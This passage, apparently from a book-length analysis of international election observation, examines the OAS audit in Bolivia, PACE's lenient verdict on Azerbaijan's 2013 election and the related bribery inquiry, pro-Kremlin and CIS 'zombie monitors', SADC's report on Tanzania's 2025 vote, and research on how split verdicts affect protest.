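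Apart from their statistical analysis, the auditors reported that officials had sent data through servers outside the agreed system, that the chain of custody for election materials was poor, and that 226 of the tally sheets they examined showed signs that one person had filled in several sheets or forged signatures. The OAS replied to its critics that these findings would justify its conclusions even without the disputed analysis. It had a point, because Morales had cleared the 10-point threshold by only about 35,000 votes. The critics answered that one literate official might fill in several sheets in a rural school, and that Morales's strongholds had produced lopsided results before. Idrobo and his colleagues tested only the statistical evidence and did not claim that the election was clean.

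Bolivia's hidden servers and doubtful forms resemble the problems that led Kenya's judges to annul an election without deciding who had won. The OAS could have similarly argued that the authorities had run the count so badly that nobody could verify the result. Instead, it cast doubt on the vote trend within a day of the election, before investigating the servers or the tally sheets.

Protests were already spreading when the OAS published its preliminary audit on 10 November 2019. Morales promised a new election that morning, but the police had mutinied and the army's commander publicly suggested that he resign, which he did the same day. More than 30 people died in the unrest before and after his departure. It is hard to say how much the OAS contributed, because the unexplained pause in reporting results and the dispute over term limits would have angered people anyway. Morales's party won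 the new election in October 2020 with 55% of the vote, under a different candidate, but that result could not settle what had happened in 2019.

Morales's supporters accused the OAS of serving the United States, its largest funder. But in May 2019 the organisation's secretary general, Luis Almagro, had angered the Bolivian opposition by defending Morales's right to run. A rushed analysis could explain the errors without any plot. The OAS did not release its consultant's data and code with the audit, so outside researchers took months to find a sorting mistake that they might otherwise have caught in days.

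## Azerbaijan in 2013: how a government won over European parliamentarians

President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan won a third term on 9 October 2013 with 84.5% of the vote, against 5.5% for his main rival, the historian Jamil Hasanli. The electoral commission reported nearly 1,300 foreign observers from 50 organisations. Soon afterwards, the European Stability Initiative (ESI), a think tank in Berlin, compared their verdicts in *Disgraced*. By its count, 49 organisations praised the election and only ODIHR refused to. This slightly exaggerates ODIHR's isolation, because the OSCE PA's delegation signed ODIHR's critical statement. But the delegations from PACE and the European Parliament, whose praise was especially valuable to Aliyev, said they had observed a "free, fair and transparent" process around election day.

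ODIHR watched 105 counts and rated 58% of them bad or very bad, up from 23% in 2008. Marin (2013), in *Election monitoring faces credibility crisis*, called this a record in ODIHR's 20 years of observing elections. At 15 counts, observers reported that officials had manipulated voter lists, results or results sheets, in some cases giving one candidate's votes to another. ODIHR didn't pick the 105 stations at random. If it had, the margin of error would have been about 9 points, which would mean that between half and two-thirds of all counts were bad or very bad. Even so, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to produce a figure of 58% from a well-run election.

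### How the delegations worked

PACE and the European Parliament sent politicians for a few days, while ODIHR's experts had been in Baku, the capital, since August:

| | ODIHR | PACE | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observers on election day** | 319 | 33 | 7 |
| **Time in the country** | Core team from 28 August, 30 long-term observers from 11 September | 7–10 October, after a two-day visit by seven members in September | A few days around the vote |
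| **Basis for the verdict** | Six weeks of reporting, and standard forms from 1,151 polling stations and 105 counts | What 18 teams saw around election day, and earlier Council of Europe reports | What the members saw around election day |
| **Who chose the people** | ODIHR picked the head by open competition; OSCE states lent most of the observers | The assembly's political groups proposed them and its leadership approved the list | The Parliament sent its own members |

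The delegations began to disagree before the vote. ODIHR's long-term observers had reported arrests of opposition figures, intimidation of their families, and television coverage that gave Aliyev 92% of the airtime. On 7 October ODIHR sent a draft of these findings to the heads of the parliamentary delegations in sealed, watermarked envelopes. At a meeting the next day, Robert Walter, the British Conservative who led PACE's delegation, and Pino Arlacchi, the Italian who led the European Parliament's, objected to its tone. ESI reports that they challenged the overall judgement without disputing specific facts.

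Walter later said that the draft presumed the election would be flawed. The arrests and the one-sided coverage had already happened by 8 October, so his complaint would have been fair only about election day itself, which nobody could yet judge. On the afternoon of the vote, Walter proposed that ODIHR publish its pre-election findings alone and that all four delegations issue a joint statement on election day. ODIHR refused to separate the two. PACE and the European Parliament broke away that evening, while ODIHR was still collecting its observers' forms. Walter says that ODIHR then withheld its election-day findings, but ESI says that the two delegations never asked for them.

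The rival press conferences took place in the same Baku hotel on 10 October. Michel Voisin, a French politician who led the OSCE's short-term observers, read out the critical statement he had agreed with ODIHR, but later that day he fully endorsed the conclusions of PACE and the European Parliament instead. Azerbaijan's electoral commission called ODIHR's statement an insult to voters. Ali Hasanov, a senior official in Aliyev's administration, said it contained no serious facts and repeated the opposition's lies.

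Some members of both parliaments disagreed with their own delegations. On 23 October the full European Parliament cited ODIHR's findings and regretted that the election had again fallen short of OSCE standards. PACE's leadership adopted Walter's report in November by a very narrow majority. Two politicians who had been in Baku with him, Marietta de Pourbaix-Lundin and Andreas Gross, told colleagues that the report was too favourable.

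### What the parliamentarians saw

ODIHR found clear signs of ballot stuffing at 37 of the 1,151 stations where it watched voting. Arlacchi's report described these as 3.2% of the stations observed and only 0.7% of the 5,273 in the country, according to the Independent Investigation Body (2018), which PACE later set up to examine corruption among its members. The lower figure is misleading because it is correct only if there was no stuffing at any station ODIHR did not visit. If the other stations were similar, about 170 in total had stuffing that an observer could notice. Walter told ODIHR's statistician that 96.8% of the observed stations had no stuffing, but observers who stay for less than an hour will miss some of it.

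Arlacchi had a better point when he complained that ODIHR had not defined a "bad or very bad" polling station. Walter added that many short-term observers had little experience and judged stations harshly for poor organisation. Such ratings do depend partly on the observer, but harsh marking does not explain observers' reports that officials had reassigned votes.

PACE's own members also noticed problems. In *Observation of the presidential election in Azerbaijan (9 October 2013)*, Walter (2013) recorded that some members saw officials break the counting rules, and that some voters demanded written proof of voting to show their employers. One results sheet gave Aliyev 100% of the vote, and officials said it came from a military unit. If 58% of counts were bad everywhere, as in ODIHR's sample, and each of PACE's 18 teams attended one count, they should have seen about ten bad ones. Even if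 they had attended only five counts, chosen at random, the chance of all five being acceptable would have been about 1% (0.42⁵). PACE's observers may therefore have seen much the same election as ODIHR's observers did, but Walter concluded that the result reflected the will of the people.

The two parliamentary delegations defended this as constructive criticism. They wanted to acknowledge progress and avoid a confrontation so that they could keep helping Azerbaijan towards democracy. Some of them also feared that Azerbaijan might leave the Council of Europe. An honest observer could reason this way, and Kelley found such motives behind many lenient verdicts elsewhere. Judging whether PACE's delegation was lenient or captured therefore depends on what is known about its members and the assembly that sent them.

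### Gifts, jobs and money

ESI had alleged in 2012 that Azerbaijan was buying goodwill in PACE with presents, including caviar, and the affair became known as "caviar diplomacy". PACE agreed to an outside inquiry only in 2017, after Italian television reported on payments to Luca Volontè, a former Italian member. PACE appointed three investigators: two former judges of the European Court of Human Rights and a former French investigating judge. They had to rely on voluntary co-operation, and ESI's *Spring cleaning* (2018) reports that Azerbaijan's delegation and Pedro Agramunt, a former president of PACE, refused to co-operate.

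Caviar was a minor part of the affair. The Independent Investigation Body confirmed that politicians and staff had accepted gifts. It considered most of the gifts symbolic and found no evidence that anyone had changed position in return. Witnesses said they had shared the gifts with colleagues or thrown them away. However, members had declared only six gifts, and some thought PACE's disclosure rules did not apply to them.

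Paid work for former members was more important. They could keep an honorary badge that let them move freely around the assembly's building, and several used it to lobby for Azerbaijan. Göran Lindblad, a Swede who had taken Azerbaijan's side over Nagorno-Karabakh, testified that a lobbying group recruited him as his term ended in 2010. The investigators noticed that other lobbyists had also been friendly to Azerbaijan while in office, and concluded that the recruitment was deliberate. Serving politicians could see that supporting Azerbaijan might lead to a job.

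Bank records showed that Eduard Lintner, a former German member, received about €800,000 from Azerbaijan between 2012 and 2014 through shell companies in Britain. He reportedly said the money came from an NGO in Baku run by Elkhan Suleymanov, who represented Azerbaijan in PACE. Lintner's society paid for private observers who praised the 2013 election. It covered travel and hotels for the group of Stef Goris, a former Belgian member. Goris denied that the group had received any money for observing.

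Azerbaijan's supporters also tried to influence who wrote PACE's reports. The member who drafts a report, called the rapporteur, has considerable control over its wording, and PACE chose rapporteurs through an opaque process. When the Norwegian politician Lise Christoffersen sought the post covering Azerbaijan, the former Finnish member Jaakko Laakso advised her not to run. Agramunt, who held that post, showed a confidential draft to the head of Azerbaijan's delegation, Samad Seyidov, and took instructions from him. Goris supplied two later rapporteurs, Tadeusz Iwiński and Agustín Conde, with a statement to send to PACE's leadership about the 2015 election.

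The most detailed evidence concerns a vote on political prisoners on 23 January 2013, nine months before the election. Christoph Strässer, a German Social Democrat, had drafted a critical report after Azerbaijan repeatedly refused him a visa. Volontè, who led the centre-right group in PACE, told its members to oppose the report. On 15 December 2012 he had advised Muslum Mammadov, a lobbyist for Azerbaijan, on how to get "friends" into the right positions and undermine the report. He received the first payments two days later, and another on 27 December. Six days after PACE rejected the report, he emailed Suleymanov to ask whether he had been forgotten after the victory. He received 19 more payments over the next two years.

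Volontè said on Italian television that the money was for a consultancy contract worth €1 million a year for ten years. He could not explain why it came through British shell companies. He blamed a misunderstanding with his accountant for a declaration to his bank that the work concerned agriculture.

Volontè's influence on the result is hard to judge. Both sides lobbied, and many members already considered Strässer biased against Azerbaijan. Some also simply voted with their group. Thierry Mariani, a French politician, said he had opposed the report only because his group did.

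### What investigators and courts established

The Independent Investigation Body found that Agramunt, Iwiński and Conde had broken PACE's ethics rules for rapporteurs. It also found that five former members, including Lintner, Goris and Lindblad, had broken the ethics rules by lobbying for Azerbaijan while keeping their honorary privileges. The investigators also believed the Ukrainian politician Volodymyr Ariev, who testified that the head of the Azerbaijani state oil company's Ukrainian branch had offered him "any assistance needed" if he backed Agramunt to lead the centre-right group.

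Walter had also broken the rules by failing to declare a conflict of interest, including in connection with the 2013 election. In 2011 he had joined a British trade mission to Baku led by his wife, whose organisation wanted meetings with the government. At her request he contacted the head of Azerbaijan's delegation to PACE, and his presence helped the group meet more senior officials. The investigators added that his wife was Turkish and that he saw Azerbaijan as a Turkic country with close ties to Turkey.

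Walter replied that objecting to his Turkish connections was like telling a French person to have no opinions about French-speaking Belgium. He said the trade mission was meant to promote British business and had the British embassy's full support. His answer about Turkey is reasonable, since family ties to a neighbouring country are weak evidence of bias. The trade mission is a more serious problem because he had used his position to get favours from a government whose election he later judged, and he had not told PACE.

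The investigators were less certain about bribery. They reported a "strong suspicion" that Agramunt was party to corrupt activity connected with his rise to lead the centre-right group, and "substantial grounds" to believe that Volontè, Suleymanov and Mammadov had engaged in corrupt activity. They left a firmer conclusion about these three to the Italian courts. De Sutter (2018), in *Follow-up to the report of the Independent Investigation Body*, stated the finding more firmly, telling PACE that the inquiry had identified three former members who engaged in corrupt activity. In 2021 an Italian court sentenced Volontè to four years in prison for taking bribes from Azerbaijani sources, according to the Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Caviar diplomacy exposed and limited concessions*. This was a trial verdict, open to appeal under Italian law.

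The investigators could not confirm witnesses' claims that envelopes of cash had changed hands in PACE or that Suleymanov controlled a €30 million fund. Azerbaijan's delegation wrote to every member of PACE expressing scepticism about the accusations. A Brussels think tank, the European Strategic Intelligence and Security Centre, argued that groups linked to ESI had organised a campaign against Azerbaijan to benefit Armenia. The think tank's co-founder had taken his own team to observe the 2013 election, and said that his company had paid for the mission.

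The investigators found no improper conduct in the 2013 mission by anyone but Walter. They did not decide whether the mission's statement was accurate, and they accepted that disagreeing with ODIHR was not in itself a breach of ethics. The bribery evidence shows that Azerbaijan could influence important people in PACE in the months before the election, but nobody has shown that it paid for the delegation's verdict.

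Azerbaijan never fully controlled PACE. In June 2015, PACE condemned the "crackdown on human rights" in Azerbaijan in a resolution based on a report that Agramunt had helped write, as commonspace.eu's *PACE condemns Azerbaijan crackdown on human rights* describes. But the same resolution repeated that the 2013 election had been free, fair and transparent around election day. It also proposed that PACE do more to observe the next election if other missions could not attend, which helped Azerbaijan a few months later.

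### Why PACE was easier to influence than ODIHR

Azerbaijani politicians sat in PACE, where they could vote and talk to their future observers throughout the year. Political groups nominated the observers, so someone who influenced a group's leader might also influence the choice. PACE named Walter as head of its mission more than three months before the election. He later testified that during that time the Russian politician Leonid Slutsky rang him several times on holiday in Turkey and offered a private jet to take him to meet Aliyev in Sardinia. Walter refused, and later turned down Slutsky's proposal for a joint report with a CIS parliamentary delegation.

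PACE also had few ways to catch a biased observer. Members declared their own conflicts of interest, so Walter could leave out his trade mission. A small delegation without long-term observers could settle its conclusions in a single meeting, where a majority could override what a minority had seen. ODIHR's figures were harder to change, because that would have meant altering many separate forms or persuading dozens of observer pairs to give better ratings.

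The OSCE PA also sent politicians on a short visit. Doris Barnett, who led its 26 observers, had never been to Azerbaijan before and had a very positive impression of the seven polling stations she visited. Yet she signed the critical statement and said that reports from ODIHR's observers troubled her. She was much like many of the PACE observers, but her organisation worked with ODIHR and had its evidence. Method therefore seems to matter a good deal, even when the observers are politicians, although Voisin had the same evidence and still changed sides.

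ODIHR's staffing probably helped as well. Experts who wanted another job would normally get it from ODIHR, so those who pleased Aliyev at the cost of accuracy risked losing future work. Arlacchi, by contrast, argued that experts were easy to manipulate because they were unelected and wanted another job. Azerbaijan also had no say in who led the mission. But most of ODIHR's observers came from OSCE governments, some of which had business interests in Azerbaijan, so its staffing was not completely independent.

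Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because hiding which polling stations observers would visit could improve the evidence but did little to protect the people who wrote the verdict from influence. ODIHR's core team spent six weeks in Baku meeting officials, and anyone who wanted to approach its head knew where to find her.

These conclusions about ODIHR are less certain than those about PACE, because the 2018 inquiry did not examine it in the same way. Perhaps nobody seriously tried to bribe its staff. But Azerbaijan's behaviour before the 2015 parliamentary election suggests that it had failed to win ODIHR over. ODIHR wanted to send 30 long-term and 350 short-term observers, and the government would accredit only six long-term and 125 short-term. It would have had little reason to keep most of them out if it had expected a friendly verdict.

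ODIHR cancelled its mission, and the European Parliament and the OSCE PA also stayed away, but PACE sent a delegation. Supporters of the trip cited the June resolution and argued that election observation was part of PACE's duty to monitor member states. Critics replied that a few days in the country could not replace ODIHR's work. In Baku the delegation split 16 to seven over its assessment. Some witnesses suspected that outsiders had written the favourable draft, but the investigators accepted that the head of the delegation, Jordi Xuclà, had written it with a party colleague's help. They criticised him only for showing it to someone outside the mission.

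### PACE's reforms and the break with Azerbaijan

PACE tightened its code of conduct in October 2017, while the inquiry was under way. De Sutter describes the main changes. Members must promise not to take payment for their work in the assembly, and must declare their interests every year for publication online. Former members who lobby for money lose their special privileges. A committee can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, and can ban a politician who seriously breaks the rules from observing elections. After the inquiry reported in April 2018, PACE's leadership asked the people the inquiry had criticised to suspend their activities in the assembly.

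These rules make paid lobbying harder to hide, but a dishonest person can still leave something off a declaration. The Independent Investigation Body therefore wanted PACE to check what rapporteurs declared. It also recommended that PACE normally stay away from an election when ODIHR has valid reasons not to observe it, and that the heads of PACE's missions make every effort to agree a common position with ODIHR. Either recommendation would have made Azerbaijan's influence over PACE less useful in 2013 or 2015. De Sutter's draft resolution merely invited the political groups to reconsider how they nominated observers.

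Azerbaijan later stopped relying on PACE's approval and did not invite it to observe the early presidential election in February 2024. On 24 January 2024, PACE voted 76 to 10, with four abstentions, not to ratify the Azerbaijani delegation's credentials, according to Vesti.az's *Азербайджан и ПАСЕ*. Panorama.am's *PACE resolves not to ratify credentials of Azerbaijan's delegation* (2024) reports that PACE cited "very serious concerns" about elections, the courts and human rights. PACE also condemned Azerbaijan's September 2023 military operation in Nagorno-Karabakh, after which the Armenian population fled.

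Aliyev says that PACE was punishing Azerbaijan for regaining territory, and that it would have acted earlier if human rights had been the real reason. The timing partly supports him, since PACE had known about the political prisoners and flawed elections for years. The vote alone is therefore not enough to show that the 2017 reforms had made PACE stricter. In August 2024 Azerbaijan barred dozens of PACE members from the country, and Aliyev made lifting the ban conditional on the return of his delegation's credentials, as Caucasian Knot reports. JAMnews' *Will PACE's message on human rights change anything in Azerbaijan?* (2026) reports that his government submitted no credentials in 2025 or 2026.

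PACE passed another critical resolution on 24 June 2026, according to the Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Azerbaijan and Georgia must comply with Council of Europe standards* (2026). PACE (2026) cited 328 reported political prisoners and condemned the detention of Anar Mammadli, an Azerbaijani election monitor. A Baku court has since sentenced him, and PACE's rapporteur on political prisoners called the conviction arbitrary. Seyidov, who the 2018 inquiry found had breached the code of conduct, dismissed the resolution as a biased "piece of paper" in APA's *Samad Seyidov* (2026).

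In July 2026 PACE's president, Petra Bayr, said in Azadlıq Radiosu's *Azərbaycanın 'qara siyahı'sındakı AŞPA prezidenti* that she was waiting for a signal from Baku. Aliyev says he wants normal relations but that PACE must move first. Azerbaijan and the Council of Europe have discussed restoring co-operation on law and justice, as Azadlıq Radiosu's *Bakıya Avropa Şurasından gələn var* reports, but PACE still has no Azerbaijani delegation.

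## The CIS and other groups that praise flawed elections

A government that cannot get ODIHR to soften its verdict can find other observers to contradict it. Azerbaijan began inviting CIS missions in 2003, and 49 organisations praised its 2013 presidential election. Some of its supporters in PACE had received money from Azerbaijan, but zombie monitors don't need to be bribed because they never intended to report fraud.

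### From the CIS to AFRIC

CIS observers were already contradicting the OSCE in 2001, when President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus won re-election. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OSCE's observers accused his government of doing everything it could to block the opposition, while the CIS mission called the election free and open. Belarusian state media gave the CIS more publicity than the OSCE.

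The following year the CIS adopted a convention on election standards, and a nominally independent group called CIS-EMO started work in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod. Hyde found the group's reports "virtually identical" to those of the CIS. A government that invited both could present what was effectively one endorsement as two.

Protests after flawed elections, known as the colour revolutions, then forced out the ruling side in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Foreign observers' criticism had encouraged the protesters, and Bush and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of friendly missions to other rulers' fear of the same fate. The CIS had started sending such missions earlier, so this fear better explains why the practice spread than how it began.

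The CIS and the OSCE have disagreed many times since. In 2004, the OSCE and the Council of Europe condemned Kazakhstan's parliamentary election, but the CIS did not (Daxecker and Schneider, *Election Monitoring*). In 2010, ODIHR found that Belarus had again failed to meet OSCE standards, while the CIS declared Lukashenko's victory legitimate (Özkaraca and Pratt 2026, *Blaming the Refs*).

ODIHR's 42-page final report on Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election described a political environment that prevented genuine competition. The CIS concluded in a ten-page report that the vote had been competitive, open and free. Observers from GUAM, an organisation of four post-Soviet states that includes Azerbaijan, said that the election had met OSCE standards, although the OSCE's own observers had found that it had not.

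CIS observers usually claim to use ODIHR's methodology, and borrowing its vocabulary makes their disagreement with ODIHR look like one between equals. In E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion*, an OSCE interviewee joked that if ODIHR's observers started wearing special hats, the CIS would wear them on its next mission.

By 2018 similar groups were working far from Russia's borders. The Association for Free Research and International Cooperation (AFRIC) appeared that year and has observed elections in Zimbabwe, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *The Globalisation of Pro-Kremlin Networks of Politically Biased Election Observation*, Anton Shekhovtsov, who studies Russian influence abroad, found no evidence at the time that Russian officials had co-ordinated AFRIC's Zimbabwean mission. But Bush and her colleagues cite his later research, from 2020, for the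 claim that people affiliated with the Russian government helped create AFRIC.

### Two missions in July 2018

Cambodia and Zimbabwe voted a day apart in July 2018, and their governments had different uses for friendly observers. Cambodia's Supreme Court had dissolved the main opposition party the previous November and banned 118 of its officials from politics. The European Union, the United States, Australia, Canada and Japan refused to observe the election, in which the ruling party won every seat. Prime Minister Hun Sen therefore needed other Western observers.

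Zimbabwe had plenty of Western observers because President Emmerson Mnangagwa had invited them back for the first time since 2002. He needed someone to offset any criticism they made.

| | Cambodia's "senior delegation" | AFRIC in Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 31 names on a leaked list, mostly European politicians | 43 by AFRIC's count, of whom Shekhovtsov could identify 17 |
| **Who let them in** | The foreign ministry sent invitations and the election committee accredited them | The electoral commission accredited them |
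| **Who organised them** | A pro-government Cambodian group and several Russians | José Matemulane, a Mozambican academic who had studied in Russia |
| **Time in the country** | Due to meet the election committee two days before the vote | At least three arrived no more than five days before the vote |
| **What they published** | Remarks to journalists, but no report or method | Joint statements and short reports, but no method |

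Many members of both groups had defended Russia's annexation of Crimea or attended events there. This alone is weak evidence that Moscow sent them, since people can sympathise with Russia without taking orders from it. Shekhovtsov has better evidence for Cambodia. Fabrizio Bertot, a former Italian member of the European Parliament, said that Oleg Bondarenko, the director of a Russian foundation, had co-ordinated the invitations that Cambodia's foreign ministry sent to Europeans. The leaked list named two members of the party Just Russia as "group coordinators". The party said it had used its membership of the Socialist International, an association of left-wing parties, to invite politicians from seven countries.

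Cambodia may have been receiving a favour in return. Two of its election officials had observed Russia's presidential election that March, and the day before the vote they signed a co-operation agreement with the Russian electoral commission. Shekhovtsov suspects that the two commissions also wanted to co-operate on friendly observation, though the published terms cover only information, seminars and similar exchanges.

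Shekhovtsov traced who organised the Cambodian delegation but not who paid for it. AFRIC said that anonymous donors supported its website, and presented its use of cryptocurrency as proof of independence. Legitimate missions also rely on outside money, but under the 2005 Declaration of Principles they should disclose who funds them. AFRIC would not give Shekhovtsov a list of its observers either, so nobody could check whether it had a conflict of interest.

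Three days before the Cambodian election, the election committee announced that observers were "the witnesses of the free and fair election". Two days before Zimbabwe's election, Matemulane said that Mnangagwa was keeping his promise of a free, fair and credible vote. Zimbabwe's state-owned newspapers reported such comments widely. AFRIC later said it had seen no sign of voter intimidation, while the EU's mission reported cases of coercion and intimidation that favoured the ruling party.

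In Cambodia, the visiting delegation ignored the months before the vote, when the government had removed its main rival. Richard Wood, of the UK Independence Party, said he knew nothing about the opposition and had come only to watch the election. Bogdan Țîrdea, a Moldovan member of parliament, said, "I don't believe in free elections." Much of what the visitors said about polling day may still have been true. Andrea Delmastro, an Italian politician, reported "no anomalies" in the voting procedures, and a government with no serious opponent has little need to stuff ballot boxes.

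Some visitors may not have known what they were joining. Four Republican state legislators from Washington State travelled to Cambodia separately from the senior delegation. After the US ambassador explained why their government considered the election illegitimate, two decided not to observe it. The other two went ahead, and one, Doug Ericksen, called the election "amazingly transparent".

### Russia's charge of double standards

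Russian officials have argued since the early 2000s that ODIHR judges post-Soviet elections by a harsher standard than others and favours pro-Western parties. After Russia's 2007 election, the Kremlin dismissed foreign observers' findings as biased and groundless. African leaders have made a similar argument by invoking colonialism. When Western governments criticised Zimbabwe's 2013 election, Robert Mugabe replied that he abided by "the judgment of Africa", meaning the approval of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc of governments.

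The charge has some merit. ODIHR's smaller missions, many of them to Western countries, often produce no figures on bad polling stations or counts, and may miss problems that a full mission would find. Kelley and Dodsworth both found that factors other than the quality of an election affect observers' verdicts. Morrison and colleagues cite other research which found that even well-known Western monitors tend to gloss over malpractice where the opposition is Islamist.

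But these studies mostly show that observers are too lenient toward some governments. Russia could cite them to demand stricter verdicts on other countries' elections, but they don't support a milder verdict on its own. Evidence of fraud in Russia also comes from people unconnected to ODIHR, such as the Moscow volunteers of 2011.

If the CIS really used ODIHR's methods, it could settle part of the argument by publishing the same kind of evidence, including how many polling stations and counts its observers attended and how they rated each one. Readers could then see where the two missions disagreed and why.

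The complaint about colonialism is a good reason to want observers from outside the West, but such observers need not be lenient. Morrison and her colleagues point to the Asian Network for Free Elections, which has a strong record of detailed, critical reports.

### Counting the low-quality monitors

Kelley's data end in 2004, before most of these groups existed. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for every international organisation that observed any of 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, leaving out long-established rich democracies. They found 141 organisations. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, when high-quality monitors attended roughly as many.

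The data averaged about 51 elections a year, so those percentages correspond to roughly 12 and 20 elections. Single years can be unusual, but the researchers also found a substantial rise over the whole period, while the number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable.

The researchers could not inspect each mission's honesty, so they used two stand-ins for it. Under one rule, an organisation is low-quality if it has not endorsed the 2005 Declaration of Principles. Under the other, it fails if, after most of the elections it observed, it published either no final report or one of only a page or two. High-quality organisations averaged 43 pages. The totals they give imply this overlap:

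| | Usually publishes proper final reports | Usually does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsed the Declaration** | 20 | 14 |
| **Did not endorse it** | 8 | 99 |

The rules agree on 119 of the 141 organisations, or 84%. Each can still misclassify an organisation. An inexperienced but honest group may never have heard of the Declaration, and an organisation can sign it and then ignore it. The researchers also use a middle category for bodies that are willing but unable to report fraud, or able but usually unwilling. It includes the African Union and the Economic Community of West African States, which says it writes detailed final reports that its members usually won't let it release.

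The classification applies to whole organisations rather than individual missions. PACE and the European Parliament count as high-quality throughout, even for their 2013 missions to Azerbaijan. The 39% therefore measures how often a certain kind of organisation turns up, and it leaves out undeserved praise from respected bodies.

A country's level of democracy did not reliably predict whether it hosted low-quality monitors. Partial democracies were more likely to host them than either the most democratic or the most autocratic countries. South Africa and Zimbabwe both host SADC, and Ukraine and Uzbekistan have both hosted the CIS. An invitation to one of these groups is therefore not good evidence that a government plans to cheat.

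Ties to Russia predicted the presence of low-quality monitors more consistently. Using the rule about final reports, the researchers estimate that a country with no exports to Russia had a 42% chance of hosting one, compared with 60% for a country that sent a quarter of its exports there. The estimates account for region, income and past hosting, but trade data do not show who asked for the observers. A government might invite them to please Moscow, or because its officials deal with Russia often and know about them. The researchers found no such link with China, which has no national elections of its own to defend.

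Membership of regional organisations made up mostly of autocracies also mattered, though less clearly. The estimated chance was 58% if a country's fellow members were deeply authoritarian and 37% if they were fairly democratic. Some of these organisations encourage members to invite their observers, and the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa calls hosting them "a sign of solidarity". Leaders can also learn from each other at summits. But the pattern was no longer statistically clear once the researchers controlled for how many organisations a country shared with Russia, so Russian-led bodies may explain much of it.

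### SADC and Tanzania's 2025 election

Bush and her colleagues class SADC as low-quality because it has not endorsed the Declaration and its member governments do not let it release final reports. They say political sensitivities leave it neither able nor willing to report fraud. Tanzania's general election on 29 October 2025 tested that claim.

President Samia Suluhu Hassan had no serious opponent. The leader of the main opposition party, Tundu Lissu, was facing treason charges, and a court had barred his party from political activity. The authorities had also disqualified the candidate of another large party. Security forces clashed with protesters on polling day, and Hassan won with 97.6% of the vote.

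SADC's observers published their preliminary statement on 3 November, the day of her inauguration, according to Mosoku (2025). It was much harsher than the coding would suggest. Citizen Digital's *SADC poll observers term Tanzania elections flawed, voters denied democratic will* quotes their tentative conclusion that in most areas "voters could not express their democratic will".

Sabasaba Updates' *SADC Observer Mission Says Tanzania Elections 'Fell Short' of Democratic Standards* (2025) reports that SADC observers saw very low turnout at every polling station they visited, yet in some places found ballots stacked neatly inside the boxes, which suggested that someone had put in several at once. Several teams saw police firing guns. The mission also objected to the constitution because it bars any court from examining presidential election results.

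SADC had more capacity than AFRIC or the visitors to Cambodia. It placed teams in 27 of Tanzania's 31 regions and produced an 18-page statement. But its mission was brief by ODIHR's standards and launched publicly only eight days before the vote. SADC's timetable (2025) scheduled most observers to leave on 1 November and long-term observers to start work that day, after the election instead of weeks before it. An internet shutdown from about midday on polling day also prevented the mission from gathering much information on the count.

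The African Union, whose observers had given Kenya's 2017 election the broadest praise, was critical too. The African Union (2025) said government restrictions had kept its mission from meeting some people, and that protests and the shutdown had cut short its work at some polling stations. It found that events before the vote conflicted with African Union principles on political participation. Hassan's government could not easily dismiss criticism from two African missions as Western interference.

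Tanzania's election was so extreme that even a timid organisation might have felt unable to praise it. allAfrica's *SADC Slams Tanzania Election As Intimidation, Arrests and Blackout Mar Vote* (2025) called SADC's statement rare and unusually forthright, so the statement is weak evidence of a lasting change. The coding also covers only the years to 2020. Still, SADC reported apparent ballot stuffing and told a member government that its voters could not express their will. It is therefore not a zombie monitor in the usual sense, and "lenient" probably describes it better.

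The coding may have confused SADC's observers with its member governments. Those governments can withhold a final report that arrives weeks after the vote, but they have less time to stop a statement that the mission reads out within days. In this case, ZimLive reports that Mnangagwa, whose country belongs to SADC, congratulated Hassan on her re-election while the mission condemned it.

Reclassifying SADC would not change the overall picture much, because it observed only 56 of the 1,067 elections (about 5%) and another low-quality monitor was probably present at many of those. When judging an individual election, though, a reader should look at what the mission did and published before relying on its organisation's reputation.

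The criticism has had little visible effect on accountability in Tanzania. A year after the vote, the authorities had arrested no one for abuses committed before or during the election, according to Human Rights Watch's *No Accountability One Year After Tanzania Election Violence* (2026).

### Do competing verdicts work?

Most voters know little about observers. Research in Africa that Morrison and her colleagues cite found that few citizens could name particular missions and that many confused observers with election officials. To voters, an unfamiliar group with an official-sounding name may therefore seem as good as any other, and one from their own region may seem better.

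Bush and Prather found that observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are autocracies, raised Tunisians' confidence in an election more than observers from the EU or the United States did. Tunisians considered the Arab League observers fairly capable and unbiased. However, the Arab League is in the middle category of Bush's later data, so the result shows that weak observers can be persuasive but doesn't show that zombie monitors can be.

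Morrison and her colleagues studied what happens when missions contradict each other. They examined 328 monitored elections for national leaders in countries that were not liberal democracies, from a sample of 115 countries between 1990 and 2012. They took the missions' verdicts from news reports because few voters read the missions' own documents. They counted a disagreement only if one mission approved of the election and another rejected it outright. Of the elections that at least one mission rejected, 44% were approved by another.

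They then counted protests, riots and other clashes over the election, starting three days after the vote and ending after a month. In an otherwise average election with two missions, their model predicts about 12 such events if both missions reject the vote and about two if they disagree. The model's coefficient for disagreement, −2.26, implies about 90% fewer events (*e*^−2.26 = 0.10). When the researchers compared elections within the same country, the reduction was about 80%.

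These effects are suspiciously large. By the main estimates, elections with split verdicts had about a third fewer protests than similar elections that no mission had rejected. If a favourable mission merely cancelled out the criticism, the two groups should have had similar numbers of protests. The gap could be due to chance, or governments that attract split verdicts may be better at preventing protest, for example by frightening people or controlling the news. The researchers still found an effect after adjusting for censorship and repression, but both are hard to measure fully.

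People may protest less because they believe the favourable observers. Even people who are sure of fraud may stay at home if the mixed verdicts make them expect a small crowd, which the police can break up more easily. A ruler can therefore benefit from mixed verdicts without convincing anyone that the election was clean. Fewer clashes may also mean fewer deaths, at least in the short term.

To test beliefs directly, Morrison and her colleagues surveyed 583 people in Turkey in December 2022. Participants read that the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had observed an imaginary presidential election won by one percentage point. Some read that both missions condemned the election, while others read that one condemned it and one approved. People who read the split verdict were more likely to call the election free and fair and less likely to support protests. The effects on support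 for threats and vandalism were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

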